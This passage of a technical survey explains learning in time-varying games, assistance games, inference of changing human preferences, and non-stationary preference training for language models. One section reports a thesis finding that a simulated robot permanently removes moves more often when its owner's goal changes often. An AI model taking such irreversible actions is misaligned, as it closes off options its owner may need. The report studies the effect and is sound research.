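| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Let n be the state of the resource, from 0 (exhausted) to 1 (full). In between, the payoffs are a weighted average of the two versions, with weight n on the full one. Let x be the share of cooperators in a large population. Under a rule called replicator dynamics, this share grows whenever cooperators earn more than defectors. With the payoffs above, the model becomes

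ε dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n),

dn/dt = n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)].

θ is the ratio of the rate at which cooperators restore the resource to the rate at which defectors use it up, and a small ε means behaviour changes faster than the resource. The last factor in each equation determines the direction of change. If θ = 2, cooperation spreads when n is below 1/2, and the resource recovers when x is above 1/3.

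When the resource is exhausted and cooperators are few, cooperation therefore spreads first. The resource then recovers, which makes defection profitable, so defectors take over and exhaust it again. Weitz and colleagues proved that, with these payoffs, the population repeats the same loop forever unless it starts exactly at x = 1/3 and n = 1/2 or with either variable at an extreme. The equations also imply that x averages 1/3 and n averages 1/2 over each loop, so long-run averages alone could suggest that the population had settled there.

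Exact repetition depends on the symmetry of the payoff table. For other payoffs, the outcome depends on two ratios. The first, for a full resource, is the advantage of defecting against a defector divided by the advantage of defecting against a cooperator. The second, for an exhausted resource, is the advantage of cooperating against a defector divided by the advantage of cooperating against a cooperator. The swings grow if the first ratio is larger.

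| Payoffs | Ratio when full | Ratio when exhausted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The table above | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 | The same loop repeats |
| Weitz and colleagues' cycling example | 0.25/0.5 = 0.50 | 0.25/1.5 = 0.17 | The swings grow |
| Their settling example | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.95/1.5 = 0.63 | The population settles at an intermediate state |

In the cycling example, the population spends longer and longer near each extreme before moving to the next. Raising a lone cooperator's payoff by slightly more than 0.5 when the resource is exhausted would bring the second ratio above 0.5 and end the cycle. This matches Weitz and colleagues' general conclusion that avoiding the tragedy requires rewarding those who cooperate while others defect when the resource is exhausted. If cooperating in that state is better than defecting only when others cooperate too, the resource ends up exhausted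 whatever the starting point.

The relative speed of the two processes does not affect the outcome in this model. It can in others, and *Limit Cycles Analysis and Control of Evolutionary Game Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (2022) cites one in which a difference in speed produces lasting cycles.

The players' preferences in the fishery do not change. A single function of n and the players' actions describes all the payoffs, as in state augmentation, and the second equation is the law of motion. The players cycle because they follow current earnings without considering how their behaviour will affect the stock.

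### Measuring how well a learner keeps up

A more general model assumes no fixed rule for how payoffs change. In a time-varying game, the players and their possible actions stay the same, but each round t has its own payoff functions uᵢ,ₜ. In *Learning in Time-Varying Games* (2018), Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues let these functions change for almost any reason, including chance and the players' earlier actions. The players know nothing about how the payoffs change and may not even know they are in a game. For example, a commuter learns how long today's route took, but not how many others chose it or what they will do tomorrow.

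External regret is a poor measure when payoffs change. Suppose a driver chooses between two routes for 100 days. One route earns 10 a day for the first 50 days and nothing afterwards, and the other does the reverse. A driver who starts on the first route and takes five days to notice the change earns 950. Either route alone would have earned 500, so the driver's external regret is −450. Regret would be zero if the driver had never switched, even though that driver would have earned only 500.

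Dynamic regret compares the player with the best action in each round:

DynRegᵢ(T) = Σₜ [max over a′ of uᵢ,ₜ(a′, a₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ,ₜ(aᵗ)].

Dynamic regret differs from external regret only in that the payoffs are indexed by time and the maximum is inside the sum. The best daily choices would have earned 1,000, so the driver who reacts after five days has a dynamic regret of 50, and one who never switches has a dynamic regret of 500. Tracking regret, also called shifting regret, lies between the two measures. It compares the player with the best sequence of actions that switches at most a given number of times.

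The tracking error measures distance from equilibrium instead of lost earnings. If xᵗ lists all the players' strategies in round t and x\*ᵗ is an equilibrium of that round's game, then

err(T) = Σₜ ‖xᵗ − x\*ᵗ‖².

For a single player, the equilibrium is the best action, but with several players, the best reply to what the others are doing can be far from the equilibrium. It can also swing from one extreme to the other while the equilibrium stays the same. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. The first wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. In equilibrium, both show heads half the time. But if the second player shows heads 51% of the time, the first player's best reply is always to show heads; at 49%, it is always to show tails.

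No learner can keep either measure low if the payoffs change arbitrarily, because past payoffs may not help predict the next ones. Suppose a coin toss decides each day which of two routes has a payoff of 1, while the other has a payoff of 0. The driver has to choose before the toss, so every strategy earns an average of 0.5 a day, while the best choices in hindsight earn 1. After a million days, the expected dynamic regret is 500,000 for any learner. The expected external regret is only about 400, because neither route alone would have earned much more than the learner did.

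Guarantees for time-varying games therefore depend on how much the game changes. One measure, total variation, adds up the changes in payoffs from each round to the next, and in a Markov game it also includes changes in the transition probabilities. Another is the equilibrium drift, V(T) = Σₜ ‖x\*ᵗ⁺¹ − x\*ᵗ‖, where x\*ᵗ is the equilibrium in round t. The two can differ greatly. For example, raising the payoff of every action by the same amount adds to the total variation but doesn't move the equilibrium.

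### Games that settle and games that drift

Duvocelle and colleagues studied games in which players choose quantities, such as how many vans to run, and each player's payoff is a concave function of its own quantity. They analysed a family of learning rules called mirror descent. In its simplest form, a player moves its action in the direction that would have raised its payoff:

xᵢᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵢᵗ + γₜ vᵢᵗ).

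Here vᵢᵗ is an estimate of the slope of player i's payoff, γₜ is the step size, and Π moves the result to the nearest permitted action.

Suppose two delivery firms run x₁ and x₂ vans a day on average, and each van earns 12 − x₁ − x₂. Firm 1's profit is x₁(12 − x₁ − x₂), whose slope in x₁ is 12 − 2x₁ − x₂, and both firms run 4 vans in equilibrium. If demand rises and the 12 becomes 15, the new equilibrium is 5 vans each. With a step size of γ = 0.2, the firms go from 4 vans to 4.6, 4.84 and 4.94 in three steps. With γ = 0.01, they need 23 steps to close half the gap. Firms adapt faster with large steps, but large steps also magnify any errors in the estimated slopes.

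This game is strongly monotone, which means that for some κ > 0 and any two combinations of actions x and x′,

Σᵢ (vᵢ(x′) − vᵢ(x))(x′ᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ −κ‖x′ − x‖².

If the players jointly move in any direction, the slopes change in a way that pushes them back, and the game has only one equilibrium. A strictly monotone game meets the weaker condition that the left-hand side is negative whenever x and x′ differ.

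Duvocelle and colleagues first considered games that settle down to a strictly monotone limit. Let Rₜ be the largest remaining difference between the slopes in round t and those in the limit, Bₜ a bound on the systematic error in the players' estimates, and σₜ² a bound on their random error. The players' actions converge to the equilibrium of the limit game with probability 1 if

Σγₜ = ∞, Σγₜ(Rₜ + Bₜ) < ∞ and Σγₜ²σₜ² < ∞.

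If the random errors are bounded, steps of γₜ = 1/t work as long as Rₜ and Bₜ shrink at least as fast as some power of 1/t. The players do not need to know which power.

The proof tracks the distance between the players' actions and the final equilibrium. Monotonicity pulls this distance down at every step, while estimation errors and the remaining changes in the game can increase it. The last two conditions keep the total of these increases finite, so the distance approaches a limit. If that limit were above zero, the downward pull would never fade. Since the step sizes add up to infinity, the pull would eventually drive the distance below zero, which is impossible.

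Shrinking step sizes work well when a game's payoffs change less and less over time, but not when they change again later. If demand rises after 10,000 rounds, firms using the step size γₜ = 1/t need about 2,600 more rounds to close half the gap to the new equilibrium. The declining learning rate in minimax-Q causes the same problem.

For games that never settle, Duvocelle and colleagues proved that players can stay close to a moving equilibrium if every round's game is strongly monotone. Suppose the estimates have no systematic error and bounded random error, and the steps shrink as t⁻ᵖ. The expected tracking error then grows no faster than

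T¹⁻ᵖ + T²ᵖ V(T).

A larger p makes the steps shrink faster. This reduces the first term, which comes mainly from noise, but increases the second, which comes from reacting too slowly. The best p depends on the drift.

| Equilibrium drift over T rounds | Best p | Bound on total error | Rounds needed to halve the bound on average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays bounded | 1/3 | T^(2/3) | 8 times as many |
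| Grows as √T | 1/6 | T^(5/6) | 64 times as many |
| Grows as T | None | T | No guarantee |

Players who do not know the drift can use steps proportional to 1/log t, which shrink very slowly. If the drift grows like T raised to a power below 1, their average error still goes to zero, but more slowly than with the best p.

To prove the bound, Duvocelle and colleagues divide the rounds into batches and compare play in each batch with the equilibrium of its first game. The learning rule does nearly as well as any fixed action over a batch, and because the games are strongly monotone, this implies that play is close to equilibrium. The comparison becomes less accurate as the equilibrium moves during a batch, so shorter batches reduce that error. But each batch also adds some learning error, so they get the bound by choosing a batch length that balances the two. The players never have to restart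 or know where a batch begins.

Players can also estimate slopes from their earnings alone, by deviating slightly at random, but these estimates are very noisy. Suppose firm 1 runs either 4.1 or 3.9 vans with equal probability while firm 2 runs 4. Firm 1's profit is 15.99 in both cases. The method divides the profit by the size of the deviation, 0.1, and gives the result the deviation's sign, so each estimate is either +159.9 or −159.9. These average to the true slope, 0. Duvocelle and colleagues show that convergence and tracking still occur despite this noise, but at slower rates.

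Strong monotonicity excludes many familiar games, such as matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma, which need different methods. In these two games, a player's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so its incentive to shift probability from one action to another doesn't weaken as it does so.

### When averages mislead

In a fixed two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, players without external regret may circle the equilibrium for ever, but their average strategies converge to it. In *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) found that the averages can fail to converge, even in very simple games, when the payoffs vary in a regular cycle, such as with the seasons, while the equilibrium stays the same.

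To see why, suppose two players choose numbers x₁ and x₂. Player 1 receives a(t)x₁x₂ and player 2 receives the negative of that, where a(t) sets the stakes at time t. The equilibrium is always (0, 0). If both players continuously follow the slope of their own payoffs, the point (x₁, x₂) moves around a circle centred on the equilibrium at a speed proportional to the stakes. Suppose the stakes are π for one hour and π/3 for the next three, and this cycle repeats. The point then covers half of the circle in the first hour and the other half in the next three. It spends three quarters of its time on one side, so its average position stays about a third of the radius away from the equilibrium, however long they play.

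Fiez and colleagues proved the same failure for matching pennies with varying stakes, under a broad family of rules that includes replicator dynamics. However, each player's average payoff does converge to the average of the equilibrium payoffs over one cycle. This is because the same equilibrium strategy works in every round, so it is one of the fixed strategies a player is compared with when external regret is calculated. A player without regret must therefore earn at least the equilibrium average. Both players do so, and since one's gain is the other's loss, neither can earn more.

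Play also repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point. In one simulation of 64 players, the strategies nearly returned to their initial pattern at time 6,226. This recurrence requires both payoffs that repeat in a cycle and a constant equilibrium. Fiez and colleagues give counterexamples for games with only one of the two.

Neither kind of average shows whether the players are near equilibrium at a given moment. To find out, researchers have to measure it round by round.

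### One algorithm, three measures

In 2019, Cardoso and colleagues proposed measuring regret by comparing the players' total payoff with the equilibrium value of a single game made by adding up all the rounds. *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) shows that this measure can penalise perfect play. In its example, the players spend the first half of T rounds on matching pennies, which has value 0. In the second half, the column player wins 1 in every round by choosing the first column. If both players follow the equilibrium of each round, the column player wins a total of T/2 from the row player. The summed game has value 0, so Cardoso and colleagues' measure gives these players a regret of T/2.

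Zhang and colleagues use three other measures. Individual regret is each player's ordinary external regret. Dynamic Nash-equilibrium regret is the difference between the total payoff and the sum of each round's equilibrium value, so it is zero in the example. The duality gap is the amount each player could have gained in each round by deviating alone, summed over both players and all rounds. It is the most demanding of the three, because gains in some rounds cannot cancel losses in others.

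Their guarantees depend on three quantities: P, the movement of the equilibria; V, the sum of squared changes in the payoffs between rounds; and W, the sum of each round's distance from the average payoffs. In the two-phase example, P = 1 and V = 4 however long the game lasts, but W = T, because each round's payoffs differ from the average by 1. The last column below gives the bounds for this example with a million rounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, so the figures indicate only the scale.

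| Measure | Bound, with Q = V + min(P, W) | Two-phase example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual regret | √(1 + Q) | 2.4 |
| Dynamic Nash-equilibrium regret | The smaller of √((1 + V)(1 + P)) + P and 1 + W | 4.2 |
| Duality gap | The smaller of T^(3/4)(1 + Q)^(1/4) and √T × √(1 + Q^(3/2) + PQ) | 4,100, or 0.004 per round |

A single algorithm achieves all three bounds when both players use it, and neither player has to know P, V or W. Each player runs several copies of a learning rule with different step sizes. A million rounds calls for ten copies, each with twice the step size of the one before. A second layer of learning combines the copies' outputs, giving more weight to copies that have done well. Large steps work well when the game is fixed or its equilibria move a lot, and small steps work well when payoffs fluctuate around a nearly constant equilibrium.

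The second layer also penalises copies whose suggestions change erratically. A player's strategy affects the payoffs its opponent sees, so erratic play makes the game seem to change more than it does. The algorithm also includes copies that always choose the same action, which Zhang and colleagues need to control the duality gap.

If the opponent uses some other method, the player's individual regret still grows no faster than about √T, but the other guarantees no longer hold. All the results assume that, after each round, a player learns what each of its actions would have earned. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the bounds are the best possible.

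### Using the last round as a forecast

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games*, obtained a round-by-round guarantee from a much simpler rule. Optimistic gradient descent uses the payoffs from the last round, uᵗ⁻¹, as a forecast for the next:

xᵗ = Π(x̂ᵗ + η uᵗ⁻¹), x̂ᵗ⁺¹ = Π(x̂ᵗ + η uᵗ).

The player acts on xᵗ and keeps x̂ᵗ as a running record based on actual payoffs. The step size η stays constant, so the learner does not become less responsive over time. This rule converges to the equilibrium in a fixed zero-sum game, where ordinary gradient descent may move away from it.

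In each round, the gap is the most that either player could gain by deviating alone. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the sum of the squared gaps over all rounds is at most C(1 + V), where V is the variation of the game and C is a constant. If V is 99 over a million rounds, then, ignoring C, the average squared gap is at most 0.0001, so the gap can exceed 0.1 in at most 1% of rounds.

The proof compares each player with its equilibrium strategy in every round. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player the value of the game, so the two players' dynamic regrets against these strategies add up to at least zero. The learning rule also puts an upper limit on that sum, and the limit is lower the more the players' strategies have moved. The strategies must therefore have moved little compared with the variation in the game. When the rule barely changes a player's strategy,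 no other action can be much better than the current one.

The measure of variation used by Anagnostides and colleagues also avoids a weakness in P. Suppose a player's two actions differ in payoff by 0.001, and which one is better alternates every round. The exact equilibrium then jumps every round, although a player who ignored the changes would lose almost nothing. Their measure can use approximate equilibria instead, with a penalty for the approximation, so these jumps add very little to it.

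The guarantee does not extend to all games. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can keep every player's dynamic regret growing more slowly than T in general two-player games, even if the payoffs never change. Such an algorithm would find a Nash equilibrium efficiently, which the conjecture rules out. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore add a mediator that learns to recommend joint actions no player has a reason to reject. For games with a common potential function, which rises whenever a player improves its own payoff, ordinary gradient descent is enough.

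### The cost of checking

A learner often sees only the reward for the action it took, so it has to test other actions to find out whether the game has changed. In *A Black-box Approach for Non-stationary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Cui and colleagues (2023) explain why this testing loses more reward when there are several players.

Suppose a single learner is checking whether an action that used to be worse by D has become the best. It has to try the action about 1/D² times to measure a difference of that size reliably. It loses D in reward on each trial, so it loses about 1/D over the whole test. For D = 0.1, that means about 100 trials and a total loss of about 10.

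Now suppose two robots follow an equilibrium, and one tests an action that earns it 0.1 less. Meanwhile, the other robot might be able to gain 1 by changing its own behaviour. Jiang and colleagues measure dynamic equilibrium regret, which adds up the largest gain available to any player in each round, so each trial now adds 1 to the regret and the whole test adds 100. For D = 0.01, the test adds 10,000, compared with 100 for a single learner.

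Another common test is to rerun the learning algorithm briefly and look for unexpected results. This is also unreliable in games, because the second run may find a different equilibrium even if the game hasn't changed.

If the players know the total variation Δ in advance, they can avoid testing by restarting on a schedule. They learn an equilibrium, follow it for a while, then discard it and learn again. The method treats the learning algorithm as a black box, so it can use any algorithm that finds equilibria in nearly constant games. For several kinds of game, Jiang and colleagues prove that the regret grows no faster than

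Δ^(1/4) T^(3/4),

apart from logarithms and factors for the size of the game. With Δ = 16 and a million rounds, this comes to about 63,000, or 0.063 per round.

A rough calculation shows where the exponents come from. Finding an equilibrium with accuracy ε takes about 1/ε² rounds, and the players may lose up to 1 in each. After that, they lose about ε per round, plus the amount by which the game has changed since the last restart. With Δ = 16 and a million rounds, these three losses balance if the players restart about every 4,000 rounds and spend about 250 of those learning.

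Players who don't know Δ have to test. Jiang and colleagues schedule tests of different lengths, and their bound rises to Δ^(1/5) T^(4/5), or about 110,000 in the example. If the variation Δ is as large as the number of rounds T, both bounds equal T. They are then uninformative for a one-step game, where regret can't exceed T because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The guarantee also requires all the players to use the same algorithm. Jiang and colleagues suggest a navigation app that every driver follows, so that no driver can find a better route alone. A driver would not have this guarantee if other drivers used different apps.

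### When the payoffs miss the change

All these theorems assume that the payoffs players receive change when their interests change. The Ericsson supervisor could not use these methods because it gets no reward signal after training. A program that does receive rewards can also fail if those rewards reflect an old interest.

Suppose the owner of the first delivery firm starts counting exhaust fumes as a cost of 6 per van. Demand is still at its original level, so both firms run 4 vans. In the new equilibrium, the first firm would run no vans and its rival would run 6. But the program still receives 12 − 2x₁ − x₂ as its slope, when the correct slope is 6 − 2x₁ − x₂, so it keeps running 4 vans. The owner gets a profit of 16 minus 24 for the fumes, or −8 per round, compared with 0 in the new equilibrium.

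In Duvocelle and colleagues' terms, the outdated reward is a systematic error of 6 in every estimate. Their full bound on the tracking error includes another term, T¹⁻ᵇ, for a systematic error that shrinks as t⁻ᵇ. If the error never shrinks, b = 0, so this term equals T and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

If the owner subtracts 6 per van from the reward, the program can adjust to that change as it would to any other. With steps of 0.2, the first firm would be down to about 0.3 vans after ten rounds.

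## Learning what a person wants while it changes, from 2016

The delivery program could adjust once its owner had set a numerical penalty for exhaust fumes, but people often can't express what they want as a number. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed that a machine could learn what a person wants from the person's actions.

### The assistance game

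Their model, now usually called an assistance game, is a Markov game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state, aᴴ the person's action, aᴿ the robot's action, and θ the reward parameter. At the start, both players know how likely each value of θ is, but only the person sees the actual value. After that, both see the state and each other's actions. The robot always aims to maximise the person's reward, which it gradually learns. For example, a robot that learns its owner wants coffee in the morning should make coffee for the owner rather than want coffee itself.

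Earlier methods inferred a person's reward function by watching them act as if no robot were there. In an assistance game, the person also has a reason to teach the robot. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If θ = 0.52, a person working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that inferred from this only that θ was above 0.5 would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. The person does better by making one of each, worth 1, if the robot takes this as a sign of near indifference and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

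Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can act optimally by tracking only the current state and the probability of each value of θ. Their proof relies on the person learning θ once, at the start, and having no other private information. They define θ as "static", so the person's preferences cannot change during the game. If θ were 0.9 when the person demonstrated and 0.1 when the robot started working, the robot's 90 paperclips would be worth 9 instead of 81. The robot works alone in that phase, so it would observe nothing that could reveal the mistake.

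### Allowing for change

Even a robot that keeps watching will be slow to notice a change if it assumes that θ is static. Suppose a person prefers either tea or coffee and chooses the preferred drink 80% of the time. Each cup of tea the robot sees then multiplies the odds that the person prefers tea by 4, and each cup of coffee divides them by 4. If the robot starts with even odds and sees the person choose tea five times, it ends at 1,024 to 1 for tea. If the person then switches to coffee, the robot needs five cups of coffee to return to even odds.

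A learner can instead allow a 5% chance that the preference switches between one choice and the next. If the odds for tea are o, then before the next observation they become

(0.95o + 0.05)/(0.05o + 0.95).

The learner then multiplies or divides by 4 as before.

| Choices so far | Odds for tea, static learner | Odds for tea, learner that allows for change |
|---|---|---|
| Five teas | 1,024 to 1 | 54 to 1 |
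| Then one coffee | 256 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| Then a second coffee | 64 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 |
| Then a third, fourth and fifth coffee | 1 to 1 | 0.03 to 1 |

The second learner's odds settle near 57 to 1 however many more teas the person chooses, and two coffees are still enough to tip them toward coffee. The static learner's odds keep growing. After 100 choices by a tea drinker, it will typically have seen 80 teas and 20 coffees, a surplus of 60 teas. If the person then starts to prefer coffee, the surplus shrinks by an average of 0.6 per choice, so the learner takes about another 100 choices to return to even odds.

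Faster reactions also cause more false alarms. A tea drinker chooses coffee one time in five, so any two choices in a row have a 4% chance of both being coffee. After two coffees in a row, the second learner would wrongly conclude that the preference had probably changed. Assuming a lower rate of change would reduce these errors but make real changes harder to detect. The right rate is hard to estimate, like any rule for how preferences change.

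Some actions provide no evidence about which of two goals a person has. Someone chopping vegetables could be making a salad or a stew, and if the action is equally likely in both cases, the odds stay the same. The learner then has to wait for a more informative action or ask.

### People who are still learning what they like

People may also change their behaviour because they have learned more about what they like, even though their preferences have stayed the same. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a robot that helps such a person. In a multi-armed bandit, a player repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards are unknown. In the assistive version, the person requests an option, the robot decides which one to take, and only the person sees the reward.

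If the person already knows the best option and only makes occasional mistakes, the robot can choose the option the person has requested most often. Chan and colleagues proved that the total expected loss then stays finite, no matter how long the two play.

The same rule can fail permanently if the person is still learning. Suppose someone's usual café is worth 0.5 per visit, while a new one is worth 1 on 70% of visits and 0 on the rest. If the first visit to the new café goes badly, a person who judges only by past results will ask for the usual one. A robot that follows the most frequent request, and breaks ties in favour of the latest, will then take them to the usual café every time. The person never finds out that the new café is better, and loses an average of 0.2 per visit.

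The robot can avoid this trap by trying every option occasionally, but less often over time, and otherwise choosing the option the person has requested most. The average loss then falls to zero if the person most often requests the option with the best results so far.

Chan and colleagues also consider someone who repeats a choice after a good result and switches after a bad one. This person's requests keep changing although their preferences never do, and on their own they would never stop choosing inferior options. But the robot can tell from each request whether the last result was good. When rewards are only 0 or 1, this lets the robot do as well as if it saw the rewards itself. A robot that interpreted every switch as a new preference would lose this information.

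Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give an example in which a change in behaviour is the only useful evidence. One button produces an apple and another a banana, but sometimes the results are reversed. If they are reversed half the time, the buttons are equivalent, so an expert's choice between them reveals nothing. But a beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples, while one who switches buttons probably wanted a banana.

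Giles and Chan also tested simulated learners moving around a five-by-five grid. There were 25 possible reward functions, so the observing program initially gave the correct one a probability of 4%. After 181 demonstrations, that probability was still barely above 4% in a program that wrongly treated the learner's behaviour as stationary. Programs that modelled learning but had the details slightly wrong usually did much better. In one set of tests, the correct reward function's probability reached at least 20% under most of the assumed learning rules.

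The wrong assumption was most harmful in the earliest demonstrations. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise before recording what they do. But in everyday use people try new things all the time, so the practice period may have no clear end.

A regular tea drinker who chooses coffee twice might have a new preference, have just discovered good coffee, or have chosen it by chance. If the preference has changed, earlier choices are out of date, but if the person was learning, their latest choices are better evidence of what they would have preferred all along. An agent that allows for both possibilities needs one model of how preferences change and another of how people learn, and a few choices may fit both models equally well.

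### Moving goals and irreversible actions

*Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal* (Mayer, 2024), a master's thesis at MIT, tests whether a robot avoids actions it cannot undo when it expects its owner's goal to change. It uses assistance games with two and four nodes, in which the goal moves between nodes and the robot can permanently remove some of the possible moves.

When the person acted randomly or approximately optimally, the robot took more irreversible actions as the goal moved more often, but it rarely took any when the person acted optimally.

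One possible explanation is that removing a move also prevents an imperfect person from making it by mistake, and a changing goal may give them more chances to make mistakes. These games are too small to show how common the effect is, but they show that expecting change isn't always enough to make a machine cautious. Designers who want a robot to preserve its owner's options may have to reward it for doing so.

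### Assistance regret

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026), studied a version in which the person's preference can change every round. The sequence of preferences θ₁, …, θ_T is fixed before play begins. In round t, the person sees θₜ and chooses an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, then chooses its own action. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. The assistant sees this reward but not what its other actions would have earned.

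The person's policy πᴴ specifies an action for each preference, and the assistant's policy πᴬ specifies a response to each action, so together they work like a code. At first, neither player knows which code is best. The person's actions may also affect the reward as well as carry information.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define the α-assistance regret as

α × max over (πᴴ, πᴬ) of Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴬ; θₜ) − Σₜ rₜ,

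where rₜ is the reward the players actually received. The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, multiplied by a fraction α. Because the policies take the preference into account, the benchmark can respond differently every round. The code stays fixed, but the preferences do not have to.

Finding the best code is hard because there are so many. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵ (about 30 billion) pairs of policies. Choosing the assistant's responses one at a time can also miss the best combination. Suppose a person has six equally common wishes for dinner and two bells, and the assistant cooks one dish for each bell.

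| Dish | Wishes it satisfies |
|---|---|
| Fish | 1, 2, 3 |
| Stew | 4, 5, 6 |
| Pasta | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

Fish and stew together satisfy all six wishes. An assistant that started with the most useful single dish would choose pasta, and adding fish or stew would then satisfy only one more wish, for a total of five.

As the menu grows, each extra dish satisfies fewer new wishes. Functions with diminishing returns like this are called submodular, and known methods can find good solutions for them quickly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed that every assistance game has this structure, and used it to design algorithms whose average regret goes to zero for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. So if the best code would earn 0.9 per round, the players are guaranteed an average of about 0.57 in the long run.

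No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless RP = NP, which would give fast randomised algorithms for many problems that most computer scientists believe have none. The proof turns a known hard problem, covering as many items as possible with a limited number of sets, into an assistance game like the one with the bells. Some games may still be much easier to solve.

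The players also have to learn the code separately. The person's algorithm uses past preferences to calculate policies for both players, then follows the person's half. The assistant does not see the preferences, so it must learn its half from the rewards, and it falls behind whenever the person changes policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that the assistance regret is at most the sum of two main losses. One comes from the person's calculation, and the other is the assistant's tracking regret, measured against a policy that changes as often as the person's calculation does. The person should therefore change policy rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly.

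The person's algorithm changes policy about √T times. An assistant's tracking regret grows roughly as √(Tp) when its target changes p times, so setting p = √T gives T^(3/4), the first of the two rates. The assistant needs to know only its own possible actions, the person's action and the reward.

The second rate is √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the best possible. To reach it, the players agree on a codebook beforehand. When the person changes policy, the person uses a string of actions to tell the assistant its new half of the code, so the assistant does not have to discover it by trial and error. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open whether players can achieve this rate without a codebook.

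After a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000 and √T is 1,000, but the full bounds also include factors for the size of the game. With five actions for each player, and ignoring unknown constants, the bound with a codebook falls below 1 per round only after about 100 million rounds, and the bound without one only after more than 200 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the factors may be larger than necessary, and the algorithms may do much better in practice, but the bounds don't guarantee anything over the number of requests one person makes in a lifetime.

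The results also require that preferences do not depend on how the players act. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the person has only two signals, and the assistant has to name the preference. In hindsight, some fixed code will have worked at least two thirds of the time, because it can cover the two most common preferences. But an opponent who knows how the players choose their policies can pick a preference each round that they will communicate correctly at most half the time. The players then lose at least 1/6 per round compared with the best fixed code, however long they learn.

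Earning half the time would still meet the weaker 63% standard with three preferences, but not with five preferences and four signals. In that case the best code works at least 80% of the time, and 63% of 80% is slightly more than half.

People do not usually choose their preferences to confuse an assistant, so this is a worst case. But someone who gets used to whatever the assistant serves also breaks the assumption, so the guarantee no longer applies.

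Even without such influence, the model requires a lot of the person, who must know their current preference, follow a prescribed algorithm and provide a reward that reflects what they want now. Chan and colleagues' café visitor could not know their current preference.

### Training language models on old comparisons

Developers of language models usually learn what people want from comparisons rather than from requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they picked. Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated in November 2026, that reinforcement learning assumes stable rewards, while human preferences "constantly drift". They may shift even while someone is labelling a long series of examples.

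Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model directly on such comparisons, assumes they all reflect one unchanging set of preferences. If people preferred long answers last year and prefer short ones now, DPO treats the disagreement as noise. The model then learns to favour long answers if there are more old comparisons than new ones.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, gave older comparisons less weight. Their method, non-stationary DPO, minimises

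L(π) = −Σ γ^(T−t−1) log σ(τ log[π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)] − τ log[π(b|x)/π₀(b|x)]).

At time t, someone compared two answers to prompt x and preferred a to b. π(a|x) is the probability that the model gives answer a, and π₀ is the model before this training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between the two terms into a probability that people prefer a, and τ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. T is the present time. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, applies to the past here, whereas in a Markov game it applies to the future. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary DPO.

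With γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 time steps. Suppose a dataset covers 100 steps evenly and people's preferences changed 20 steps ago. The comparisons made since the change are 20% of the data but have 65% of the total weight.

Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, using simulated changes in preference.

| Simulated change | Result |
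|---|---|
| Answers to opinion questions shift gradually from those typical of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | Non-stationary DPO predicted current preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO |
| One automatic judge of answers suddenly replaces another | The advantage reached as much as 20 percentage points when the judges disagreed often and the change was recent |
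| The standard shifts gradually from helpfulness to safety | The advantage was over 10 points |
| No change | The two methods did equally well |

Adding the date of each comparison to the prompt did not help ordinary DPO much. The model could have learned from the dates which preferences belonged to which period, but Son and colleagues tested it on the present, and it had no training data from that period.

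The method's success depends partly on choosing a suitable γ. In the experiments on helpfulness and safety, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the time of the change, which a developer would not normally know. In a simpler simulation, though, values of γ from 0.5 to 0.9 led to similar final accuracy. The method's theoretical guarantee assumes a known limit on how much preferences can change in total. If that limit is held constant, the error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Standard methods need only four times as much when preferences don't change.

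Discounting comparisons by age also reduces the weight of evidence about preferences that have not changed. An old comparison that favoured correct arithmetic is as useful as a new one, but it loses weight at the same rate as one about a passing fashion. Non-stationary DPO accounts for changes that happened before training, but the finished model stays the same until its developers train it again.

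### Stored preferences that go out of date

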